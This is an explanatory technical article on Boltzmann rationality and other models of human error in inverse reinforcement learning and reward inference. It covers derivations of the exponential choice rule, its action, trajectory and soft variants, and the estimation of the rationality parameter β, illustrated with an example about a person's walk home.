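# Boltzmann rationality and other models of human error in reward inference

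## Why does inferring what people want require a model of their mistakes?

In machine learning, reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers use reward inference because for many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, while people's behaviour reveals a lot about what they want. But people make mistakes, so any method that infers wants from behaviour has to assume something about how what people do differs from what would serve them best. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so mistakes are random and serious ones are rare.

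Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what people want from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it, but stated the problem for "observed, optimal behavior", which leaves out mistakes. Control engineers had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1960s, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which also lists current uses in robots, driverless cars in heavy traffic and route planning in Google Maps. The psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp propose that people do something similar when they learn each other's preferences, by working backwards from the choices they see using a model of how people make decisions.

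### A walk home

Suppose Ana walks home from work every evening. At the first corner she can take the park path, which gets her home in 10 minutes, or the high street, which takes 14 minutes and passes a bakery. Her situation at any moment (where she is, whether she has bread in her bag) is a state, and each turn or purchase is an action. The sequence of states and actions over one whole walk is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of taking the high street at the first corner.

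Let her reward function charge 1 for every minute of walking and credit 6 for a fresh loaf. The park walk then has a total reward of −10, and the high street walk, with bread, has −8. These totals are also the Q-values of her two actions at the first corner. A Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The last part of that definition matters: the −8 for the high street presumes that Ana does stop at the bakery. If she turned up the high street and then forgot the bread she would end on −14, but the Q-value takes no account of later lapses. (Most technical work also discounts rewards that come later, which the example ignores.)

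An observer who does not know Ana's reward function sees her take the park path. Perhaps a loaf is worth less to her than four minutes of walking, or perhaps it is worth more and she was distracted when she reached the corner. The observer cannot tell which from the walk alone. To judge how likely each explanation is, the observer needs some idea of how often Ana goes past things she wants.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

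That view is the human model: the assumed probability of each choice given a reward function. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model of this sort a forward model, since it runs from goals to predicted choices, and they call the calculation in the other direction an inverse model. Bayes' rule supplies the inversion. For a reward function r and an observed choice c,

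P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of r given the observed choice. The middle term is the human model, which statisticians call the likelihood. The last term is the prior, the probability of r before any choice is observed. The sign ∝ means that the products still need scaling to add up to 1 across all the reward functions under consideration. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe this calculation as inverting a decision-making process.

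This way of doing IRL goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. They gave an example with only four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. They also assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. Assuming a fixed policy lets the observer treat the choices as independent given the reward function, and so multiply their probabilities.

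For the human model itself they used an exponential. In the notation that has since become common, a person facing a choice set C, the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, picks c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the rule in this form for whole trajectories and note a variant for single actions, in which the Q-value takes the place of the reward. The exponential has several derivations, from psychology, economics and statistics. The number β is the rationality parameter, which somebody must set or estimate, and it fixes how strongly value drives choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever it is worth. As β grows the probability piles up on the best option, and in the limit the person never picks anything else.

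With β = 1, Ana takes the high street on about 88 evenings in 100, because the two Q-values differ by 2. If she valued the loaf at 14, the gap would be 10, and she would stray into the park about once in 22,000 evenings. So the rule describes the pattern of her errors as well as their number. The more value an error would lose her, the less often she makes it.

### One choice, four conclusions

A choice between two options shows how much an inference about what someone wants depends on the model of how they choose. A person can pick A or B. Under hypothesis 1, A is worth 1 to the person and B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2, the values are reversed. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the person picks A.

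If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they pick A with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under hypothesis 1 and 0.27 under hypothesis 2. The prior is even, so it cancels, and hypothesis 1 has a posterior probability of 0.73, but other models of error give different posteriors.

| Assumed chooser | Chance of picking A under hypothesis 1 | Chance of picking A under hypothesis 2 | Posterior of hypothesis 1 |
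|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always errs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The observation is the same in every row, but the models lead to different actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine minimizes its expected loss over its posterior by following the policy that is best for the average reward function. Here the average worth of A is the posterior probability of hypothesis 1. A machine with either of the first two models will therefore fetch the person A, one with the third has no reason to prefer either, and one with the fourth will fetch B.

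Whether more data helps depends on the assumed model of error. Under the Boltzmann rule, each pick of A multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1, so three picks in a row raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.95. At β = 0, even a thousand picks would leave it at 0.5. Setting β = −1 means assuming that the person leans towards the worse option, so one pick of A lowers the probability to 0.27 and three picks lower it to 0.05. If the person in fact leans towards the better option, the extra picks move the posterior further towards the false hypothesis.

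Nobody builds machines on the assumption that people always err, as in the last row of the table, but behaviour alone cannot rule it out. A perfect chooser who wants A and someone who wants B but always chooses wrongly will both pick A every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the same point about whole policies, since behaviour that maximises a reward function also minimises its negative, and the two accounts predict it equally well. Watching for longer cannot decide between them, and the problem is not limited to choices between two options. We can reject the second account only by assuming that people mostly do things that are reasonable given their goals, which is sensible but is still an assumption about error.

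### What one slip does to perfect rationality

Assuming that people make no errors, as the first row does, is risky. Jeon and colleagues show that when β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every alternative. Any reward function that violates one constraint gets probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

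Suppose the person from the example, who does want A, picks it four times and B once by accident. The choice of B rules out hypothesis 1, which is true, and the choices of A rule out hypothesis 2. Both hypotheses now have probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot rescale them to sum to one. Adding more candidate reward functions does not help much, because only those that value A and B exactly equally are consistent with all five choices. The machine would then infer that a person with a clear preference and one lapse is indifferent. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the choice of B cancels one choice of A, so hypothesis 1 has probability 0.95, the same as after three choices of A and none of B.

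Slips of this kind are close to certain in any long record. Someone who goes wrong on 1 step in 100 will complete a flawless sequence of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. This practical problem first pushed engineers towards noise models. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) adopts an exponential model because real demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that someone who loses a game of chess has made at least one move that led to a forced loss, and that a machine that assumed perfect play might conclude that the player "preferred to lose". Psychologists have been documenting violations of the axioms of rational choice since the 1970s, and Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of human rationality is false.

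There is some experimental evidence that allowing for error improves reward inference. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither agent's errors followed the Boltzmann rule, but the Bayesian method still recovered reward functions closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error model, though, because the Bayesian method also averaged over many reward functions while the older algorithm returned one, and some of the gain may have come from that.

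In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to allow for mistakes without assuming any particular pattern of them. Instead of assigning a probability to each choice, they set an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best achievable reward, and they keep every reward function that satisfies all the bounds. In the example, a person who picks A four times in five gets an average reward of 0.8 under hypothesis 1, a shortfall of 0.2, while under hypothesis 2 the shortfall is 0.8. A bound of 0.3 correctly keeps hypothesis 1 and rules out hypothesis 2. A bound of 0.1 rules out both, including the true one, and a bound of 0.9 keeps both.

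Kim and colleagues prove that if no bound excludes the true reward, their method can converge on the right set of reward functions in cases where an exponential model stays wrong by a fixed amount. But somebody has to supply those bounds. The remaining reward functions also include useless ones, such as the one that values everything equally, under which nobody can make a mistake, so Kim and colleagues have to add further rules to avoid them. The method therefore still needs a theory of error, though a much weaker one, consisting of a single number for each person.

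### When the goal is whatever people want

How much an accurate error model matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two uses. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept a reward function that misdescribes the driver's motives, provided that the robot drives well, but someone who wants to understand those motives needs an accurate one. A machine meant to do better than its demonstrators also needs an error model to identify which parts of their behaviour to drop, which is why Paul Christiano, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, calls that model "the main affair".

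The second use is central to a well-known proposal for safe AI. Russell argues that giving powerful machines fixed objectives is a mistake, because people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistance game formalises these principles. In it, a human and a robot act in the same environment to maximise the same reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as the human acts. Bajgar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as one way to put the three principles into practice, and they use the Boltzmann rule, which they call standard,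 as the likelihood.

In such a design, the robot never observes the reward it is supposed to maximise. It learns about that reward only through the human model, which gives the likelihood of the human's actions under each possible reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief after an action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done if the reward had been different. If the robot assumes the wrong policy, it will pursue the wrong goal, and it has no separate measurement of the true reward to check against. Skalse and Abate think that outside narrow domains no human model will ever be completely free of such errors. They consider the three models in common use (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a relative of it called maximal causal entropy) far too simple for real people.

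All of these models also assume that the person has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that IRL and assistance games represent doubt about which utility function (here, a reward function) a person has, but never about whether the person has one. The A/B example makes the same assumption, because its two hypotheses account for all the probability and each assigns the person a definite preference. If someone has no view on which is better and took A because it was nearer the door, the model still gives a 73% probability that they prefer A.

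## Where does the exponential choice rule come from?

The 73% in that last example depends on the exponential in the choice rule. The rule is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who found that the probability of a gas particle being in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy. If we read reward as negative energy and β as inverse temperature, his formula becomes the rule for human choice. This resemblance is no reason to think that people choose this way. The arguments for the rule come from psychology, economics and information theory, and they rest on different assumptions about what a mistake is.

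### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the assumption, now called Luce's choice axiom, that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. Suppose Ana takes the high street about seven times as often as the park path. If the council opens a third route along the canal, she may use both old routes less, but the axiom requires that she still take the high street about seven times as often as the park path. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, pairs it with a second axiom, that every option has some chance of being chosen.

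These two assumptions give the rule most of its shape. Take any option as a yardstick, say the park path, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over the park path when only those two are open. By the axiom, the same odds hold in every larger choice set, so the probabilities of the options are always in proportion to their v's. (If the park path is not in the set, we can add it, read off the proportions and take it away again, because the axiom guarantees that removing it leaves the other odds alone.) Probabilities have to add up to 1, so

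P(x | C) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

where the sum runs over every option y in the choice set C.

Luce's axiom does not by itself produce an exponential. Stanford University's teaching slides *Reward Models* add it as a separate step by setting v equal to the exponential of the reward. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so for a single choice this step only relabels v. It becomes a claim about people once the reward is defined independently of their choices, for example as minutes of walking. Setting v equal to the reward itself would also satisfy Luce's axiom, and someone facing options worth 3 and 1 would then pick the better one three times in four.

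To get the exponential, we also have to assume that only differences in reward matter. If Ana moves house and every route gets ten minutes longer, exp(β × r) shrinks by the same factor for every route, so the odds between them stay the same. No other continuous function of the reward has this property. It is convenient in long tasks because rewards already collected drop out of the calculation. But it is a strong assumption about people, since saving four minutes must count as much on a five-hour hike as on a 14-minute walk home.

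### Noise in the values

Luce's axiom doesn't explain why Ana's choices vary, but an older theory does. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that the value a person puts on each option fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the highest value at that moment. The momentary value is the reward plus noise, and the person makes a mistake when the noise gives a worse option the highest value.

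Thurstone assumed Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, which is natural if many small influences add up. That does not give Luce's rule. To get the rule exactly, the noise on each option has to be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long upper tail, in which the chance of a value below y is exp(−exp(−y)). (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, and other writers call it the double exponential or extreme value distribution.)

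The derivation starts with two options, A and B. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, as the statistician Germán Rodríguez notes, so the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This is the exponential rule for two options. With more options, A wins if it beats the best of its rivals. The next step relies on a property given in the University of Chicago notes, that the highest of several values with Gumbel noise also has Gumbel noise. We can therefore replace A's rivals with a single option whose reward is log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over those rivals. The two-option formula then gives exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(y)), where the sum now includes A. Dividing the noise by β puts β into the exponent, so in this derivation β measures how steady the person's valuations are.

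McFadden also reports the converse, that independent noise with the same distribution on every option gives Luce's rule only if the noise is Gumbel. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that this is true once people choose among three options, but that some other distributions give the same rule if people only compare pairs. So even a perfect fit to choices between pairs would not show that the noise is Gumbel.

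The shape of the noise has little effect on how often common mistakes occur, but a large effect on how often serious ones do. Ana takes the high street on 88 evenings in 100 with Gumbel noise at β = 1, and on 86 with Gaussian noise of the same spread. If she values the loaf at 14, she walks through the park about once in 22,000 evenings with Gumbel noise, but once in 57 million with Gaussian noise. An observer who sees her in the park and assumes Gaussian noise will therefore treat that walk as about 2,600 times stronger evidence against a taste for bread than one who assumes Gumbel noise would.

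Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for the Gumbel distribution. It does have a practical advantage, since the Gumbel model needs only a sum of exponentials. McFadden wrote in 1976 that a flexible Gaussian model was impractical to fit with standard algorithms once there were more than four options.

The noise may also come from changing preferences rather than error. McFadden points out that one person whose values fluctuate is mathematically the same as a population of people with different, fixed values, each of whom chooses perfectly. Ana may want bread only on some evenings, in which case her walks through the park are not mistakes. A machine that treats them as mistakes and steers her to the bakery every evening makes her worse off on the evenings when she wanted to get home. Benavoli, Facchini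 and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will also look irrational to a machine, since she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. A machine cannot tell from the choices alone whether they reflect error, changing preferences or options the person cannot compare.

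### Entropy and the tolerated shortfall

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule without any noise in the values. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for a good enough option instead of finding the best one. They model this by setting the person's average reward to the best available reward minus a shortfall, ε. Many patterns of choice have this average, so they select the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. They argue that any other selection would assume information about the person that the observer does not have.

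The calculation is a standard one. We maximise the entropy while holding the probabilities to a total of 1 and the average reward to its required level, with a multiplier for each constraint. At the maximum,

log p(x) = β × r(x) + constant

where β is the multiplier on the average reward. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann rule.

For a given set of options that are not all worth the same, each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the shortfall is the probability of picking B. A shortfall of 0.27 then corresponds to β = 1, 0.05 to a β of about 2.9, and 0.5 to β = 0. A shortfall above 0.5 requires a negative β.

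The correspondence between β and average loss changes with the stakes, though. At β = 1, Ana's slips lose her an average of 0.24 an evening, which is worth about 14 seconds of walking. If the loaf became worth 14 to her and she still tolerated the same average loss, her β would have to drop to 0.37. An observer who keeps β at 1 implicitly assumes that she now tolerates a loss of less than 0.001. So if a person tolerates the same average loss whatever the stakes, a constant β misdescribes them.

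Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer takes an option that meets a threshold. If Ana's threshold were −12, she could take either route home without favouring the better one, and she would never take a route worth −13. The derivation requires only that her *average* meet the threshold, which allows her an occasional terrible choice and makes her favour the better of two acceptable routes. The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is a rule for what an observer with little information should assume. The rule would be sound even if Ana's mistakes followed a different pattern that the observer had not yet noticed.

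### When thinking has a cost

The same mathematics can also describe the person instead of the observer. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) suppose that a person starts with probabilities p0 of choosing each option, before considering what the options are worth on this occasion, and that moving away from p0 takes effort. They require this effort to depend only on probabilities, to be greater for less likely events, and to add up over successive changes. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, only a logarithm meets these conditions. Making an event of probability q certain therefore takes an effort of −(1/β) log q, and each halving of the possibilities takes the same effort.

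The person then picks the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p0(x))

which is the average reward minus the cost of moving from p0 to p. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(β × r(x))

If thinking takes almost no effort, β is very large and the person almost always picks the best option. If β is 0, the person chooses according to p0. The ordinary Boltzmann rule is the special case in which p0 gives every option the same probability.

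An observer who overlooks p0 can infer the wrong reward. Suppose the bakery is new, and from habit alone Ana would still walk through the park on four evenings out of five. With β = 1 and the usual rewards, she now takes the high street on 65% of evenings. An observer who assumes she has no habit will conclude that the loaf is worth 4.6 to her, although it is actually worth 6.

Matějka and McKay derive a similar formula from the economic theory of rational inattention. In their model, a person does not know what the options are worth and can learn more, but learning lowers their payoff by λ for each unit by which it is expected to reduce their uncertainty. The person first decides what to find out and then takes the option that looks best. Ana might set off for the bakery without knowing whether it has sold out, because phoning ahead is too much trouble. Matějka and McKay prove that, under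 the best strategy, the person picks option i, with true payoff v_i, with probability proportional to exp((v_i + α_i)/λ). The weights α_i depend on λ and on what the person believed beforehand, but not on the true payoffs. If the options all looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ.

When the options did not look alike at first, the model can produce patterns of choice that noise in the values cannot. Adding an option can make an existing one *more* likely to be chosen, for example because the new option makes it worth finding out more before choosing.

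These derivations at least give a reason why people make mistakes, and the reason fits some everyday choices, since people take more care over buying a house than a sandwich. But the derivations assume that the person strikes the best possible balance between reward and effort, and finds that balance without any effort. If thinking takes effort, working out how much to think should too. The exact exponential also depends on measuring effort by entropy. A person whose effort grows in some other way, say with the number of options to look at, would make mistakes in a different pattern.

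### How the rule reached AI

Engineers and cognitive scientists began using the rule at about the same time. In their 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir multiplied the optimal Q-value by a constant and put the product in the exponent. They interpreted the constant as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used a similar model to study how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked which goal each figure was heading for. The answers closely matched those of a Bayesian observer who assumes that the figure plans its route and picks actions by the exponential rule. This is evidence about what people assume when they watch others, but it doesn't show that people's own mistakes follow the rule.

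Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008, starting from a different problem. They described each trajectory by a list of features, such as the distance driven on each type of road. Of the many probability distributions over trajectories whose average features matched those of the demonstrations, they chose the one with the highest entropy. The calculation is the same as for the satisficing person, but with one multiplier for each feature, and the resulting probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They interpreted that weighted sum as the reward, and applied the method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Cundy and Filan (2018) write in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that work on IRL since then has tended to build on either the Bayesian or the maximum entropy framework. In 2010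 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published a revision, maximum causal entropy, which correctly handles actions with random outcomes.

### Actions, trajectories and the soft policy

People call all of these methods Boltzmann-rational, but the methods put different quantities in the exponent. They all agree when a person makes a single choice whose outcome is certain. When one choice leads to another, they can give different predictions from the same reward function and β.

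In the *action version*, which Ramachandran and Amir use, the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Here Q is the optimal Q-value, which assumes the person makes no later mistakes. Cundy and Filan also describe a self-consistent variant, in which Q is the expected reward if the person keeps making mistakes at the same rate. They note that more than one policy can satisfy this definition, though this caused them no trouble in practice.

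In the *trajectory version*, the person picks a whole trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward), as if choosing it from a list before starting.

The *soft version* is the policy that comes out of maximum causal entropy. It works backwards from the end of the task, like ordinary planning, but where an ordinary planner would give a state the value of its best action, this one uses a smoothed maximum:

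V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V over the states that might come next

The person then picks action a with probability exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))). The first of these equations has the same logarithm of a sum that appeared when all of A's rivals were combined into one. Ortega and Braun derive nearly the same expression for the value of a choice to someone for whom thinking takes effort. Researchers call the pair the soft Bellman equations, after the Bellman equations that define value in ordinary planning.

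If the environment is deterministic, the soft version and the trajectory version are the same. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the exponents add. Each step contributes β times its reward, plus the V of the next state, minus the V of the current one. The V's of the states in between cancel, leaving β times the total reward minus a constant, which is the exponent in the trajectory version.

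The action version still differs from the other two. Suppose the bakery also sells buns, and the high street walk comes to −8.5 if Ana buys a bun instead of a loaf. She can still forget to buy anything, which leaves her on −14. In the action version, the bun makes no difference at the first corner because buying a loaf is still the best thing to do on the high street. She still goes that way with probability 0.88. In the other two versions, the probability rises to 0.92 because there is now a second good way to complete the walk. In Cundy and Filan's self-consistent variant, it falls to 0.86 because Ana allows for the chance that she will buy the bun even though she prefers the loaf.

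When outcomes depend on chance, the predictions of the trajectory version and the soft version can differ by much more than a few percentage points. Suppose Ana can take the park path, worth −10, or wait for a bus. One time in ten the bus comes at once and her total is −2. Otherwise it is late and her total is −20. Waiting averages −18.2, so it is worse than the park path. The usual way to extend the trajectory version to such cases is to weight each trajectory by the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its reward. At β = 1, the versions predict the following:

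| Version | Ana turns up the high street (buns on sale) | Ana waits for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| Trajectory | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Soft | 0.92 | 0.0003 |

The trajectory version predicts that Ana will wait for a bad bus almost every evening. The exponential makes a total of −2 so much more probable than one of −10 that it hardly matters that she has only a one-in-ten chance of getting −2. In effect, the model lets her choose whether the bus is late as well as which route to take. It implies that when she waits, the bus is late only about once in seven million times, when it is actually late nine times in ten. According to Ortega and Braun, when their formula is applied to events outside a person's control, it describes an optimist who, as β grows, believes only in the best possible outcome.

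This makes the inferred reward wrong. Ana actually avoids the bus, and an observer using the trajectory version, which makes the bus look attractive, can explain this only by supposing that she dislikes buses. To match the soft version's predicted chance of waiting, the observer would have to infer a dislike worth nearly 14 minutes of walking, which she does not have. Maximum causal entropy avoids the error because it maximises only the randomness of the person's own actions, each given what has already happened, and leaves the probabilities of outside events unchanged.

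### Do people make mistakes like this?

Apart from the optimism about luck, all the versions share a theory of error. A mistake is a random slip, independent of earlier slips, and the odds of making it fall exponentially with the reward it loses. Each derivation shows that the rule follows *if* the odds between two options don't depend on the others, or the noise is Gumbel, or the observer knows only an average, or thinking carries the penalty Ortega and Braun suppose. None shows that people behave like this. The four derivations agree partly because the exponential follows easily from a few convenient assumptions, such as additive penalties, so their agreement is weaker support for the rule than it may seem.

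It is hard to test whether people satisfy the assumptions. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that testing the classic axiom requires data from every possible choice set. With ten options there are 1,013 sets of two or more, which is more than most experiments could cover. Luce thought a reliable test would need very large amounts of data. The axiom is also known to fail when options are near-copies of each other, an objection the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960.

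*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) gives some direct evidence from perceptual judgements. Two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, with and without payoffs that favoured some answers. Their answers departed significantly from Luce's model, especially with the payoffs, but not from a version of Thurstone's. Two people judging loudness can't settle how people choose between things they want, but the experiment does show that Luce's axiom can be refuted. In support of the exponential rule, Cundy and Filan cite successful uses of it to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements.

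The link between the cost of a mistake and its frequency looks weakest when the mistake costs little but is easy to spot. For example, two tickets for the same coin toss might both pay £10 on heads, while on tails the first pays nothing and the second pays £1. The second ticket is worth only 50p more on average, so with β = 1 and a reward of 1 per pound, the rule predicts that people will choose the first 38% of the time. Hardly anyone would, because the second is obviously better. Loomes and Sugden reported in 1998 that models like Luce's predict far more of these choices than people make. The reverse happens with mortgages, where bad choices can cost thousands of pounds but people still make them because the offers are hard to compare.

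A large loss also can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. If Ana believes the bakery shuts at seven when it shuts at six, she will walk there for nothing at half past six every evening, however much she wants the bread.

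## What does the rationality parameter do, and can it be estimated?

The exponential rule uses a single number, β, to describe all of these mistakes, whether they come from haste, ignorance or a confusing mortgage offer. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, researchers tend to leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to fix it at a rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback.

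### Only the product shows

Ana takes the high street on 88 evenings in 100. Under the Boltzmann rule, this means that β times the gap in value between her two routes is 2. The gap could be 2 with β at 1, or 1 with β at 2. Observing her for a thousand more evenings would not show which is right, because β and the reward enter the rule only as a product. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same holds for the soft policy in longer tasks. An observer who assumes a β twice as large will infer a reward function half the size.

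This is harmless for many purposes, because halving every reward doesn't change which action is best. A machine that always picks the highest-scoring action will therefore behave the same with either β. The choice of β matters when something else fixes the size of the reward.

Suppose the observer assumes that each minute of walking lowers Ana's reward by 1. The high street takes four minutes longer, so the observer infers that a loaf is worth 4 + 2/β to her. That is 5 if β is 2, 6 if β is 1, and 8 if β is 0.5. Of these three values, only β = 0.5 would lead the observer to send her on a seven-minute detour for bread.

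Knowing the size of a change in reward also makes it possible to estimate β. If roadworks add a minute to the high street and Ana's share of evenings there drops from 88% to 73%, the logarithm of the odds falls from 2 to 1, so β is 1 per minute. An observer who measured time in hours would get 60 from the same behaviour, so a value of β is meaningless without the units of reward. A prior on the size of the reward also constrains β, but less strictly. In their grid experiments, Bajgar and colleagues assume that the reward of each state comes from a bell curve centred on −1, which makes any β that would require much larger rewards less probable.

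β also matters when we combine several kinds of feedback, because rescaling the reward can absorb one β but not the ratio between two. Suppose a person tells us they prefer A, then picks up B in a hurry. With β at 10 for answers and 0.1 for hurried actions, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that they want A. With β at 1 for both, the two observations cancel out.

A machine that chooses its own questions also needs β to predict how much it will learn from each answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback when β is high, but that comparisons between two trajectories are more informative when β is low, even if people are equally reliable at both. A demonstrator can choose from every possible trajectory, and most of these reveal little about the reward function, so a careless demonstrator will often choose an uninformative one. A comparison can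 offer just two trajectories that differ in a way that matters to the reward. This counts against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

### Fitting β on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much this matters when the size of the reward is fixed. Simulated people moved across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles towards a goal in the corner. The reward function gave each of four colours a number, scaled so that the four numbers formed a vector of length 1. An observer considered 1,000 candidate reward functions and received five pieces of feedback, which were all demonstrations, all comparisons, or all emergency stops, in which the person chooses when a robot should halt.

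One observer assumed β = 1 and another was given the true β. A third fitted β in an earlier calibration phase. It gave the simulated person four known reward functions to pursue, one at a time, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that made the responses most probable. The score was regret, which is 0 for an observer that does as well as if it had been given the true reward and 1 for an observer that does no better than chance.

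The fitted values of β were off by only about 0.05 on average, and the observer that used them did about as well as the one given the true values. The observer that assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that, but only slightly worse when they were more reliable.

### Too high is worse than too low

β sets how much an observer learns from one choice, so an observer who overestimates it will learn too much from slips. Return to the person who wants A, worth 1 to them, and not B, worth 0. Suppose the observer has good grounds to start at 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the person then picks B by accident. With β at 1, the probability that they want A falls from 0.9 to 0.77. With β at 0.2 it falls to 0.88. With β at 5 it falls to 0.06, and a machine acting on that belief will fetch the wrong thing. The cost of a low β appears when the starting belief is wrong. If the person really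 wants B and picks it every time, an observer with β at 1 needs three picks to come round, and one with β at 0.2 needs eleven. In this example, underestimating β costs patience, and overestimating it costs a wrong action after a single slip.

Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with short proofs. If a choice earns L less reward than the best option, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × L). This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so any mistake counts more strongly against the true reward function.

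They also claim that when a person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is among the best explanations at any β. This is false in general, and the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.6, and the person picks A, a reward function that puts the two further apart gives that choice a higher probability than the true one does. However, the true reward function always gives a perfect choice among n options a probability of at least 1/n, so a low β cannot make it explain the choice worse than a model of random choice would.

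The asymmetry applies to how well the machine acts. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, underestimating β did increase the error. This error matters to anyone who wants to understand a person's motives, the second of the two uses of reward inference that Skalse and Abate distinguish.

Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with their own method. They tested every pairing of true and assumed β across four values, from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect, with 30 random seeds. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one, which made it more cautious about drawing conclusions from a small sample. With more demonstrations, matching the true value mattered more, though a slight underestimate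 still seemed better than an overestimate.

More data does not remove the error altogether. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from a wrong β when the mismatch is small. The loss has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that does not. The second part is at most

(β_true / β_assumed − 1)² × a constant that depends on the task

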